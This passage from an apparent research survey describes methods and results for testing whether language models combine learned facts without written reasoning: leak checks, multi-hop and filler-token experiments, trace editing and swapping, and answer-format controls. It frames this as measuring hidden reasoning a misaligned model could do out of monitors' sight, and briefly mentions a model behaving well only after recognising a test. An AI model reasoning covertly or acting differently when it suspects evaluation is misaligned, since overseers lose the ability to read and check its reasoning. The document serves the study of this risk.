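3. Report the leak rate for each model and each condition. If the finetuned model leaks more often than the untrained one, the leaks can look like an effect of the training.
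4. Compute the score once without the leaked answers and once counting them as wrong.
5. Run control questions that the model should be able to answer only in writing.

A leak rate of 0.3% can move a score by about 0.3 points, which hardly matters when the difference between scores is ten points. At 60%, neither way of scoring gives a usable number, and the experimenters need a stricter method.

### Greenblatt's chains of facts

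Greenblatt's study of natural facts shows what models could do under such conditions around the end of 2025. Each question starts with a whole number the model must recall, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, or the number of representatives a US state has. That number then identifies an element, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America contest in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer questions then ask for the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or the prize winner's date of birth. For example, one three-step question asks for the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining equals Pushkin's age at death.

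Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5% and the model would have to recall a fact at every step. This ruled out phrases like "the 17th US president", which is practically another name for Andrew Johnson. To check the questions, Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5, which answered 96.8% of them correctly with written reasoning and knew 99.7% of the single facts. The questions aren't very diverse because they use only a handful of templates, and unlike Yang and colleagues, Greenblatt didn't search training text for shortcuts.

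Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and wrote the start of its replies. This unusual set-up may have made the model perform worse. Greenblatt also thought it a bit less than 10% likely that reasoning OpenRouter didn't return had significantly inflated the results. The model stayed near chance on four-step questions, which it should have solved if it had been using hidden reasoning. Raising the 20-token cap a lot, which would have allowed more hidden reasoning, also made little difference.

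| Model and prompt | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. The scores also depend a lot on which facts are used. With better-known facts, Opus 4 with filler rose from 31% to 52% on two-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award. So the 60% score doesn't show how often Gemini 3 Pro can combine two facts in general.

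Greenblatt also ran a version in which the prompt contained a table of the possible facts for each step, so Opus 4.5 only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step questions. Matching text is easier than remembering facts, but this suggests that the number of steps alone didn't make Opus 4.5 fail the four-step questions in the main test.

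### Adding facts instead of chaining them

When a question chains two facts, the model can't look up the second until it has found the first, but when a question asks for the sum of two facts, the model can look up both at the same time. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning, and posted two test questions on the forecasting site Manifold.

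The easier question is the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Euler's age at death. When Greenblatt tried it around the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in all 128 attempts. The harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model has to look up one more fact after it has the sum. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts.

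Greenblatt then generated many questions of both kinds. With the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right, but only 7.3% of the questions that also asked it to name the element with that number. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% and 36.0% right, respectively. Adding a lookup that depends on the sum lowers accuracy far more than adding one the model can do alongside the first. Describing a test only as "combining two facts" omits whether one lookup depends on an earlier result, which matters most for the test's difficulty.

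Gemini's wrong answers were also often close. On sums of six facts, where the median answer was 288, it came within 10 of the right number 75% of the time. Scoring only exact answers would miss most of that knowledge.

### Whether filler and repeated questions count

Some of the best scores above depend on filler or on repeating the question. Both are allowed if the no-reasoning condition is meant to keep the model from writing the fact. A count from 1 to 300 is the same for every question, so it can't contain or hint at Tartu, and repeating the question adds no information.

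Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, since the activations there can draw on the whole question. Repeating the question also lets the model process its beginning again with the end already in context.

Several results fit this explanation. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5 got 71.8% of the multiplications right without filler and 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated many times after the question. It got only 73.4% right when the same filler came before the question, where the filler couldn't help it process the question. Filler also does more than signal the model to try harder, since Opus 4.5 did equally well when the prompt didn't mention the filler, and Greenblatt found that changing how the prompt described it made almost no difference.

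Filler helps with learned facts too. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3, a large open model, questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On sums of two learned facts, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21.1% to 24.1% with filler, while Kimi K2, another open model, improved from 27.3% to 35.6%.

But filler doesn't always help by letting the model do more work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. In a test without worked examples, the model still got 60.7% of the multiplications right, compared with 60.9% with normal filler and 57.3% with none. Filler can also do harm for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Lists of animals or fruits lowered Qwen3.5-397B's score from 90.6% to nearly zero because the model stopped using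 the short answer format and produced long outputs.

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, assessed the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview and judged that the model gained a little from filler. The company argued that the computation filler allows must be almost strictly parallel, since a fixed count can't carry an intermediate result from one step to the next. Parallel work can still help with a chain of steps if the chain fits into the available layers, which may explain why filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions. With more positions, the network may have more chances to find each fact, even though the longest possible chain stays the same. Brauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without it, but spread over many positions.

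Experimenters should report results with and without filler separately. Greenblatt considers the scores with filler more representative of the risk from a misaligned model, because a model will usually have some unrelated text it can use for computation. Scores without filler are better for comparing models, because the benefit of filler varies greatly with the model, the task and the type of filler.

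### What a single forward pass can do

A leak check can show that the model never wrote the fact. To claim that a single forward pass was enough, the experimenters also have to show that the model had determined the right answer by its first token. This claim still holds if they supply filler in the prompt, because the network processes the question and the filler together before it produces any output.

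When the model writes the filler itself, it runs a separate pass for every token. But in an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whether the model or the experimenter typed "1 2 3". Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication with filler it wrote and 80.7% with filler it was given. However, a model asked to write filler can write something else. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 to write filler and not to reason in words, and it complied in 71% of attempts.

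Only the scores without filler or repeats show whether the network needs more computation than the question alone allows. For Gemini 3 Pro, these scores are 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions.

The amount of computation in a forward pass varies between models. Larger models often have more layers, and some designs use the same layers repeatedly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* (September 2026) describes a looped network that sends its activations back to the first layer for another round instead of writing out an intermediate result. This would let information return to lower layers, which otherwise requires a written token. A looped network might, for example, find "Hay" in a late layer and then use an early layer to look up where Hay was born.

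The question became practical when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, amid press reports that it uses looping. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, still called this architecture a rumor that month. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article in the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the longest chain of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, looping has not made a pass vastly deeper, though it could still use the same depth better.

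### Results for GPT-6 Astra

Astra is much better at answering without written reasoning than the models Greenblatt tested. One measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour for Astra, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for Astra, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes.

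These numbers are rough. Redwood Research used Opus 4.5's own guesses of how long people would need, and the Astra estimate covers a different and broader set of tasks. Astra also scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks behind its estimate, so those ten were too easy to locate its limit precisely. Time horizons are also weak evidence about learned facts in particular, because a long mathematics problem may need hardly any.

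Hand-written chains of facts give a more direct comparison. One chain goes from a capital city to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. The question can make the capital easier or harder to find. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with 20 or 50 attempts per question.

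| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the one farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the one farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The prompt told both models to give the answer as their first token, and the provider reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Both also failed all 20 attempts at a cipher that came with one worked example, which would be surprising if they had been using hidden reasoning. This is only one chain, from a set of 24 prompts, and a model may not need every step. For instance, getting from Ulm to the Danube may take little effort because the two are so closely linked. Still, even the Belgrade version requires the model to find the inventor, count the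 letters and name the element. Four-step questions, which Greenblatt could use to check Gemini 3 Pro for hidden reasoning, are probably too easy to serve as a control for Astra.

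## Separating knowing a fact from stating it first

When a model reasons in writing before answering correctly, its reasoning often contains the fact under test. A model that writes "Maarja Tammerand was born in Tartu" and then answers "Estonia" knows her birthplace, but it may have been able to use that fact only because it wrote it down. This possibility is the stated-fact confound. It also applies to behaviour, since a model might behave well in its developer's tests only after writing "this looks like one of the tests".

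Comparing accuracy with and without written reasoning can't show how much stating the fact itself contributes, because writing out reasoning also gives the model more computation, brings in related facts, and may put the model into a mode that its training favoured. Experimenters have to vary these factors separately.

### Even and odd birth months

In the best-known early demonstration, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The training text contained five versions of each biography, worded differently and with the sentences in random order. When asked directly, the models recalled nearly every birth date and 98% of the majors.

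Allen-Zhu and Li then finetuned the models on a question that needs one more step, whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. They used 10,000 people for finetuning and tested the models on 50,000 others, whose biographies had been in the training text but about whom the models had seen no such questions. Some models saw only examples with an immediate answer. Others saw a mixture in which half the examples named the month first, as in "October. Yes." Allen-Zhu and Li call the month a hint, although the model has to produce it itself in the test.

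| Finetuning | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints | Answers immediately | 75.9% |
| With hints in half the examples | Answers immediately | 80.3% |
| With hints in half the examples | Writes the month first | 94.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. The scores of 80.3% and 94.2% come from the same model, so the 13.9 points between them are a better estimate of what writing the month contributes than the difference people usually quote, between 75.9% and 94.2%. Those two scores come from models with different finetuning.

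Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether the model's accuracy matched what it wrote. It named the right month for 91.0% of the people. If it always answers correctly after the right month and guesses after a wrong one, its accuracy should be

91.0% + (9.0% × 50%) = 95.5%,

which is close to the 94.2% they observed. So most of the errors came from writing the wrong month, and the model seldom misjudged a month it had written correctly. (If it actually relied on the wrong months, it would do slightly worse than guessing on them, because only five of the other eleven months are even or odd like the right one. The prediction would then be 95.1%.)

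The same check works for questions that need two facts. When the model had to subtract one person's birth month from another's, it named a month correctly 78.1% of the time, so it should have had both months right about 61% of the time. Including lucky guesses raises the predicted accuracy to 64.2%, and the model scored 61.5%.

This calculation is worth doing in any experiment where the model states the fact, because it separates errors of recall from errors in using what the model recalled. It can't show by itself that the model read the month from its own text, because a model that recalled the month internally, used it and also wrote it down would fail on the same people. But such a model should do about as well when it has to answer immediately, and this one lost 13.9 points.

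### What the small models could not do immediately

The results for majors were more extreme. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" number from 0 to 99 and asked the model for the remainder after dividing that number by five. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Even after finetuning on 50,000 people, the model was right 31.6% of the time when it answered immediately, compared with 99.3% when it named the major first.

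Yet it could immediately give the luckiness number itself for 91.7% of the people. After finetuning on 10,000 people, it could also immediately give the birth month as a number 91.6% of the time, but it could say whether the month was odd or even only 75.9% of the time. The models could therefore retrieve a fact and produce a new label for it without writing the fact down. They had much more trouble learning to sort the facts into groups. This may be because each luckiness number identifies a single major during finetuning, while each remainder fits twenty.

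Sometimes a model can state a fact only after writing the facts that came before it in training, even when it doesn't need them for reasoning. Models that could recall "October 2, 1996" in full often failed when asked only for the year. In the training text the year always came after the month and day, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models had to write those first. Likewise, when every biography named the employer before the employer's city, the models could give the two in that order but did badly in reverse. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies solved the second problem. Experimenters who write their own training documents should therefore vary the order of the facts. Otherwise, a model may fail without written reasoning only because it can't start in the middle of a memorised sequence.

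Training the models to write the fact first hardly improved their accuracy when they had to answer immediately. Finetuning with these hints raised immediate accuracy from 75.9% to 80.3% on the even-month task, and from 23.6% to 24.1% on the remainder task when it covered 10,000 people. Finetuning the models on direct recall questions beforehand made almost no difference, nor did padding the answer with a few meaningless words. A larger model finetuned on 2.5 million examples was barely above chance, at 1.2%, when it had to subtract one person's luckiness number from another's immediately, but it got 78.9% right when it named both majors first.

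Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on real people whose birth dates it could almost always give correctly. When asked which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for births between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for births between 1900 and 1910, where guessing would have scored 54.5%. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that GPT-4 was trained on less data about people born between 1900 and 1910. The narrower range also makes the question harder, because knowing roughly when someone lived no longer helps.

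They suggested that these limits might be inherent to such models and hard to overcome by scaling. Results from newer models clearly contradict the strong version of that claim. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-step questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, and Llama 3 8B partly succeeded with mixed facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

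The problem persists, though. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each length. The models' immediate answers often contradicted their own figures, even though following those figures would have made the answers more accurate. The answers depended partly on which item came first in the question and which was more famous. The largest models relied on their figures more than the small ones did, especially when the figures were accurate.

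### Written reasoning also helps a model recall

In the birth-month experiment, the models already had the fact, and writing it down helped them use it. Writing can also help a model recall a fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced three reasoning models to leave their reasoning empty, and the models' scores on two sets of factual questions fell by 6.9 points on average. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 60.1% to 45.2% on one set. Ma and Hewitt point out that this reasoning needn't be deductive or even make sense to a human reader, as long as it helps the model recall the fact.

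In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to estimate how often models store facts they can't recall directly. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could answer questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, the share they couldn't recall fell to 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and a much smaller share of those that weren't stored.

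A model can pass a test of single facts with reasoning on and still be unable to recall some of those facts with reasoning off. Experimenters should test each single fact under the same conditions as the main question. Otherwise, they may conclude that stating a fact helped the model take the second step when it only helped with the first.

### Separating mode, computation and content

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's written reasoning with their own text to find out why reasoning helps recall. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which need only one fact, such as who wrote a certain book. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash because its reasoning can be turned on or off, which let them compare the same weights with and without it.

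The simplest replacement was the single sentence "Let me think." This puts the model in reasoning mode but gives it no new information and almost no extra computation. If the model still does better than with reasoning off, the cause is probably the mode itself, perhaps because the model saw more examples of that mode in training.

A second dummy trace repeated the same sentence until it was as long as the original reasoning. The repetition adds no content, so any further improvement must come from the additional tokens, as with the filler in the previous section. The model consistently did better with the longer dummy than with the single sentence. Compared with reasoning off, the longer dummy raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. These gains include any effect of turning reasoning mode on, so only the difference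 between the two dummies isolates the effect of the extra computation.

On the first set, results improved as the dummy trace lengthened the input to about 2,000 tokens, then got worse. A dummy trace much longer than the original reasoning could therefore make the extra computation look less useful than it is.

To test the content of the reasoning, Gekhman and colleagues then had another model extract the facts from each original trace and remove anything that only repeated the question. They also removed any statement that revealed the correct answer or the tested model's original answer. They supplied the remaining facts either in place of the reasoning, with reasoning on, or as extra context in the prompt, with reasoning off. Each version had its own dummy of about the same length.

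| Condition | Reasoning | Added text | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | off | none | no |
| One-line dummy | on | one sentence | no |
| Length-matched dummy | on | as long as the original reasoning | no |
| Facts as reasoning | on | list of facts | yes |
| Dummy for those facts | on | as long as the list | no |
| Facts in the prompt | off | list of facts | yes |
| Dummy for those facts | off | as long as the list | no |

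In both modes, the facts helped considerably more than dummy text of the same length. This effect is factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the wanted fact easier to recall. For example, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it had listed all ten kings. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the tenth king and put the other facts in the prompt, the model named him correctly, but with the dummy text it named the seventh. This example may not be pure priming, since the model could also use the list to rule out the other nine names. But the facts still helped when a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, even those that didn't link it to the question.

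How much of the benefit comes from the reasoning's content depends on the measure. On nearly the same questions, ordinary reasoning was right 27.9% and 56.9% of the time on a single attempt, only slightly more often than dummy text of matched length. Gekhman and colleagues were more interested in whether the model could find the answer at all in up to 100 attempts. By that measure, dummy text of any length did clearly worse than real reasoning, and the short lists of facts recovered most of the gain.

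For the Tammerand question, an experimenter would remove "Tartu" and "Estonia" from the extracted facts and keep others, such as her teachers and her first symphony. If the model answers "Estonia" more often with these facts than with dummy text of the same length, they have helped it recall her birthplace, and it has used the birthplace without writing it. Another run would restore the sentence about Tartu, and a control run would instead add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Only the additional gain from the Tartu sentence over the control measures how much stating the fact helps. The experimenter would also need to check the related facts, because "she studied with other Estonian composers" would reveal the answer without mentioning where she was born.

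### Facts that are only commentary

A model may also write the fact down when its answer doesn't depend on doing so. It could retrieve Tammerand's birthplace internally, arrive at "Estonia", and then write that she was born in Tartu because an explanation usually appears at that point. The trace would look the same as one in which the answer depended on the written statement.

Lehmann and colleagues saw signs of this when they let three Qwen3 models reason before comparing two items. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points, but the answers still didn't always agree with the figures the models had given separately. In many of the traces they read, the model seemed to decide first and then produce numbers that supported its choice. In others, it wrote numbers different from those it gave when asked directly. They read only a sample and didn't count the cases. The order of the text can't prove when the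 model decided, since it could decide internally before writing anything. Checking the activations can help, but an experimenter who can only see text has to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

### Deleting or altering the statement

Suppose a trace reads "Tammerand was born in Tartu", and the model then answers "Estonia". The experimenter can delete the sentence, or change Tartu to Riga, the capital of Latvia. The model should then have to answer immediately, because if it is allowed to keep reasoning, it will often write the fact again.

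| Answer after deletion | Answer after changing Tartu to Riga | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Estonia | The statement was idle commentary |
| Estonia | Latvia | The model reads the statement but can do without it |
| A guess | Latvia | The model needs the statement |
| A guess | Estonia | The false statement helped the model recall the true one |

Each edit alone leaves an ambiguity. If the model still answers "Estonia" after the deletion, it may have relied on the sentence in the original run and recalled the fact internally only once the sentence was gone. If it answers "Latvia" after the change, it uses what it wrote, but it might have been able to answer without it. Together, the two edits distinguish a model that can use the written statement from one that needs it.

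A false statement also conflicts with what the model learned, so a model that normally relies on its text may ignore it. Even then, an answer of "Estonia" after "born in Riga" is informative, because it can't have come from the altered sentence. It could have come from a stored conclusion or from her Estonian-sounding name, so the shortcut checks still apply.

Either edit can also fail just because it makes the text odd. A sensible control is an equally large edit that keeps the relevant meaning, such as replacing "born in Tartu" with "a native of Tartu" or deleting a sentence about her hobbies.

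### Swapped reasoning and the locked files

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, applied this approach to actions. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a simulated file system with log files that were either locked or unlocked. The models had to move only the unlocked ones to an archive. The prompt contained every event so far, so a model could always work out which files were locked.

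For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi made two copies of a prompt that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. The model wrote its reasoning separately for each copy. They then exchanged the two reasoning traces and had the model choose its next command.

| Prompt | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B moves the file | Qwen3.5-9B moves the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
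| File locked | File locked | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
| File locked | File unlocked | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 cases. When the file really was unlocked and the reasoning was the model's own, it moved the file in only 45, because it often did something else first. The swapped reasoning therefore reproduced almost the whole difference. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the prompt affected the move in at most two pairs.

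Changing only the statements about the lock had much less effect than the full swap. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced "locked" with "unlocked", or the reverse, wherever the reasoning explicitly described that file. As a control, they put the original word in capitals instead. Across both models, the real edit changed whether the file moved in just one pair. It did make moving a locked file more probable, but only by about a quarter as much as the full swap did.

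The model had probably already drawn conclusions from the lock statements, and the edit left those conclusions in place, so the edit alone can't show that the statements were unused. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked but still had a note not to touch it, and the model left the file alone. The edit also missed statements such as "it's unlocked" and sentences about several files at once. As Mouseli and Moayedi say, changing a finished trace tests how the model uses that trace, but not how it arrived at the plan. To test that too, an experimenter could change the first statement of the fact, cut everything after it, and let the model continue.

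Other controls suggest that the content of the reasoning as a whole mattered. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 21 of 43 attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 3 of 52 when it used its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length gave no clear benefit. Even with an accurate table of all the locks right before the command, the model did not follow the rule reliably, breaking it in 32 of 101 attempts.

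When a later event had reversed the lock, so that the model had to update the information first given in the prompt, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed its moves after the swap.

The lock information was always in the prompt, so this study supplies a method but no evidence about learned facts. An experiment on learned facts would have to create the two copies by training rather than by editing the prompt. It could finetune two copies of one model, teaching one that Tammerand was born in Tartu and the other that she was born in Riga, then swap their reasoning about which country she was born in. If the Tartu model answers "Latvia" after reading the Riga model's reasoning, it is following the text over what it learned in training. If it answers "Estonia", it is relying on its training instead. The experimenters would also need each model's answers without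 any reasoning, because following a supplied trace doesn't show that a model needs one.

### Labelling when the fact appears

Before editing anything, experimenters need to know which traces contain the fact and where. A workable procedure is:

1. Mark the decision. For a question, this is the first word that commits the model to an answer, which may come in the middle of its reasoning, as in "so she must be Estonian". For an action, it is the first plan or command that depends on the fact.
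2. Collect everything the model could have read before that point, including any hidden reasoning field, the visible reply, its messages in earlier turns and its notes.
3. Write down what counts as stating the fact. Indirect statements should count, such as "she was born there" if "there" refers to Tartu.
4. Give each trace one of four labels: the fact appears before the decision, it appears only afterwards, only related facts appear beforehand, or nothing relevant does. Record separately whether the stated fact is correct.
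5. Have people label a random sample without seeing the final answer or the experimental condition, and report how often they disagree with the automatic labels.

The sample should include traces that the automatic search marked as lacking the fact. Mouseli and Moayedi checked 30 sentences that their rule accepted as statements about a lock, and all 30 were. But of 30 sentences the rule rejected, 11 also stated whether a file was locked. A rule like that is good for finding sentences to edit, but it would wrongly put many traces in the "nothing relevant" group.

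These labels describe what the model wrote, and only the edits can show whether that text affected the decision. A fact that appears only after the decision can't have influenced it through the text. A fact that appears beforehand may have been necessary, helpful but not necessary, or had no effect.

### Why traces that omit the fact are a biased sample

Skipping the edits and measuring accuracy only on traces in which the model happened not to state the fact has the same flaw as discarding leaked answers. Whether the model states the fact probably depends on how hard the question was.

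Suppose a model answers 100 questions about well-known composers and 100 about obscure ones. It gets 90% of the well-known ones right whether or not it first states the composer's birthplace. It gets 80% of the obscure ones right when it states the birthplace first and 20% when it doesn't. The model tends to write more when a question is hard, so it omits the birthplace in 80 of the questions about well-known composers and only 20 of those about obscure ones.

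The traces without the birthplace then contain 72 + 4 = 76 right answers out of 100, and those with it contain 18 + 64 = 82. Stating the fact seems to add 6 points. The model would score 55% if it had to omit the birthplace every time and 85% if it always had to state it, so the true difference is 30 points. The first comparison understates this difference because the traces without the birthplace were mostly about easy questions.

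The bias can also go the other way. If a model leaves out the birthplace mainly when it can't recall it, many traces without the birthplace will have wrong answers, and stating the fact will seem to matter more than it does.

Gekhman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked whether false facts in the reasoning lead to wrong answers. On one set of questions, traces led to the right answer 71.1% of the time when all their facts were correct and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. But hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared traces for the same question. The difference remained but appeared much smaller, which suggests that difficulty explained a good part of the original difference.

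Comparing attempts at the same question is less biased than pooling attempts across questions, but some bias remains. The model may recall the birthplace easily on some attempts and not on others, and skip writing it on the attempts where recall is easy. The experimenters therefore have to choose, preferably at random, which attempts to remove the statement from, and count every attempt in the result, including those in which the model writes the fact again.

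## What a failure without written reasoning shows

Suppose the model finetuned on documents about Maarja Tammerand answers "Estonia" when it can reason in writing, but does no better than chance when it must answer immediately. This null result has several possible causes. The model may be unable to use her birthplace without writing it down, but some of the other possible causes have little to do with using facts internally. Each needs its own control.

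| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the birthplace | Have it complete a sentence from the training documents |
| The answer format doesn't trigger recall | Ask for the birthplace alone, in exactly the format of the main question |
| The model retrieves the birthplace but doesn't combine it with the second fact | Put equivalent facts in the prompt and ask the same kind of question |
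| The inference takes too many steps for one forward pass | Shorten the chain, or add filler tokens |
| Answering at once puts the model in an unfamiliar mode | Ask easy, unrelated questions under the same conditions |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model, so finding one problem doesn't rule out the others.

### Whether the model learned the fact

A test of whether a model has stored a fact should give the model as much help as possible without revealing the answer. In their test for stored facts, Calderon and colleagues did this by giving the model the text that originally preceded the fact. They turned reasoning off because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had never stored.

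By this measure, the strongest models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two was often more than 25 percentage points. The models also had trouble answering reversed questions, yet when given several options, they picked the right answer as often as they did for ordinary questions. So a model's failure to produce a fact about an obscure person is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

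The equivalent test for Tammerand is to give the model the opening of a training document, cut off just before "Tartu". If the model can't complete it, the finetuning has probably failed, and the two-hop result isn't evidence about whether the model uses the fact internally.

### Identical facts, different practice

A model can also learn a fact thoroughly and still fail to produce it when the request has a different form. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, mainly using Pythia-410M, a small open model, with made-up pairs of countries and capitals.

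The experiment used two copies of the model, each trained in two stages. In the first stage, one copy was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms: a statement, a question with its answer, a short dialogue, a command ("Name the capital of A: B.") and a label ("Capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Each new fact appeared about eleven times.

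Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts in eight forms. Only one of these forms, the plain statement, had appeared in either stage. The table gives the average share of capitals recalled over eight training runs.

| Request | Earlier practice with statements only | Earlier practice with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
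| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

In the last row, where the prompt is written like an item in a list, recall was 0.0% for the statements-only copy and 97.7% for the other. Both copies had the same training on the new facts, so the difference must come from their earlier training. Both gave the right capital about the same probability after the original wording, so there was no sign that one had learned the facts better. Training the statements-only copy four times as long on the new facts left its recall through the list form at 0.0%.

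The practice facts didn't have to be true. Recall through the list form was 63.9% after practice with wrong capitals and 90.0% after practice with currencies. So the model had learned how to respond to a kind of request, and could apply this to facts it learned later.

The last few words of the request mattered most. When Jang and colleagues changed the list form to "- Capital of X is", the statements-only copy recalled 94.8% of the capitals instead of none. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before a request didn't change which forms worked, so such filler probably wouldn't fix this kind of failure.

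### Changing the state just before the answer

To find out what the last words do, Jang and colleagues examined the activations at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. They ran the statements-only copy on "The capital of X is" and saved the context state at one layer. Then they ran it on "- Capital of X:" and replaced the new context state with the saved one. Replacing activations in one run with those from another is called activation patching.

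Recall through the list form rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap, which put the list form's state into the statement, cut recall from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither a random state of the same size nor a swap at the token for the country's name restored any recall.

The model must have retrieved the capital of X from its own weights, because recall was almost as high with saved states that could not have contained it. A state saved from a sentence about another country's capital gave 95.1% recall, and one from a sentence about a currency gave 94.6%. Much of the effect came from a single direction in the activations, the difference between the states after "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding that direction alone raised recall to 92.1%.

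In another experiment, Jang and colleagues changed the context state only during training. While the model learned the new facts as ordinary statements, they shifted this state towards the states that other forms of request produce. When tested later without any shift, the model recalled 94.3% of the capitals after "The capital of X:", compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after training with random shifts. The state in which a model learns a fact therefore affects which requests can retrieve it later.

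### Consequences for terse answer formats

Many no-reasoning tests end in "Answer:", while finetuning documents are usually written in full sentences. Much the same mismatch hid the capitals. Written reasoning can remove it, because the model can write "Maarja Tammerand was born in", as in its training documents, and then complete the sentence. Some of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from wording, even if the model doesn't need the fact in its context.

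How serious this is depends on the model. Without training on other forms, Qwen2.5-1.5B still recalled 60.3% of the capitals through the list form, while Llama-3.2-1B recalled 4.8%. Chat models are trained on many questions with short answers, so they may behave more like the copy trained on five forms. Jang and colleagues tested no chat models and none above 1.5 billion parameters, and they expect scale and instruction tuning to matter.

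The control takes little work. The experimenter asks for Tammerand's birthplace in the same format as the main question, with the same worked examples and final words. If the model fails here but can complete "Tammerand was born in", the format is the likely cause. The experimenter can then reword the question, or add unrelated facts in the test format to the finetuning data. Those facts don't mention Tammerand, so the model can't learn the answer from them.

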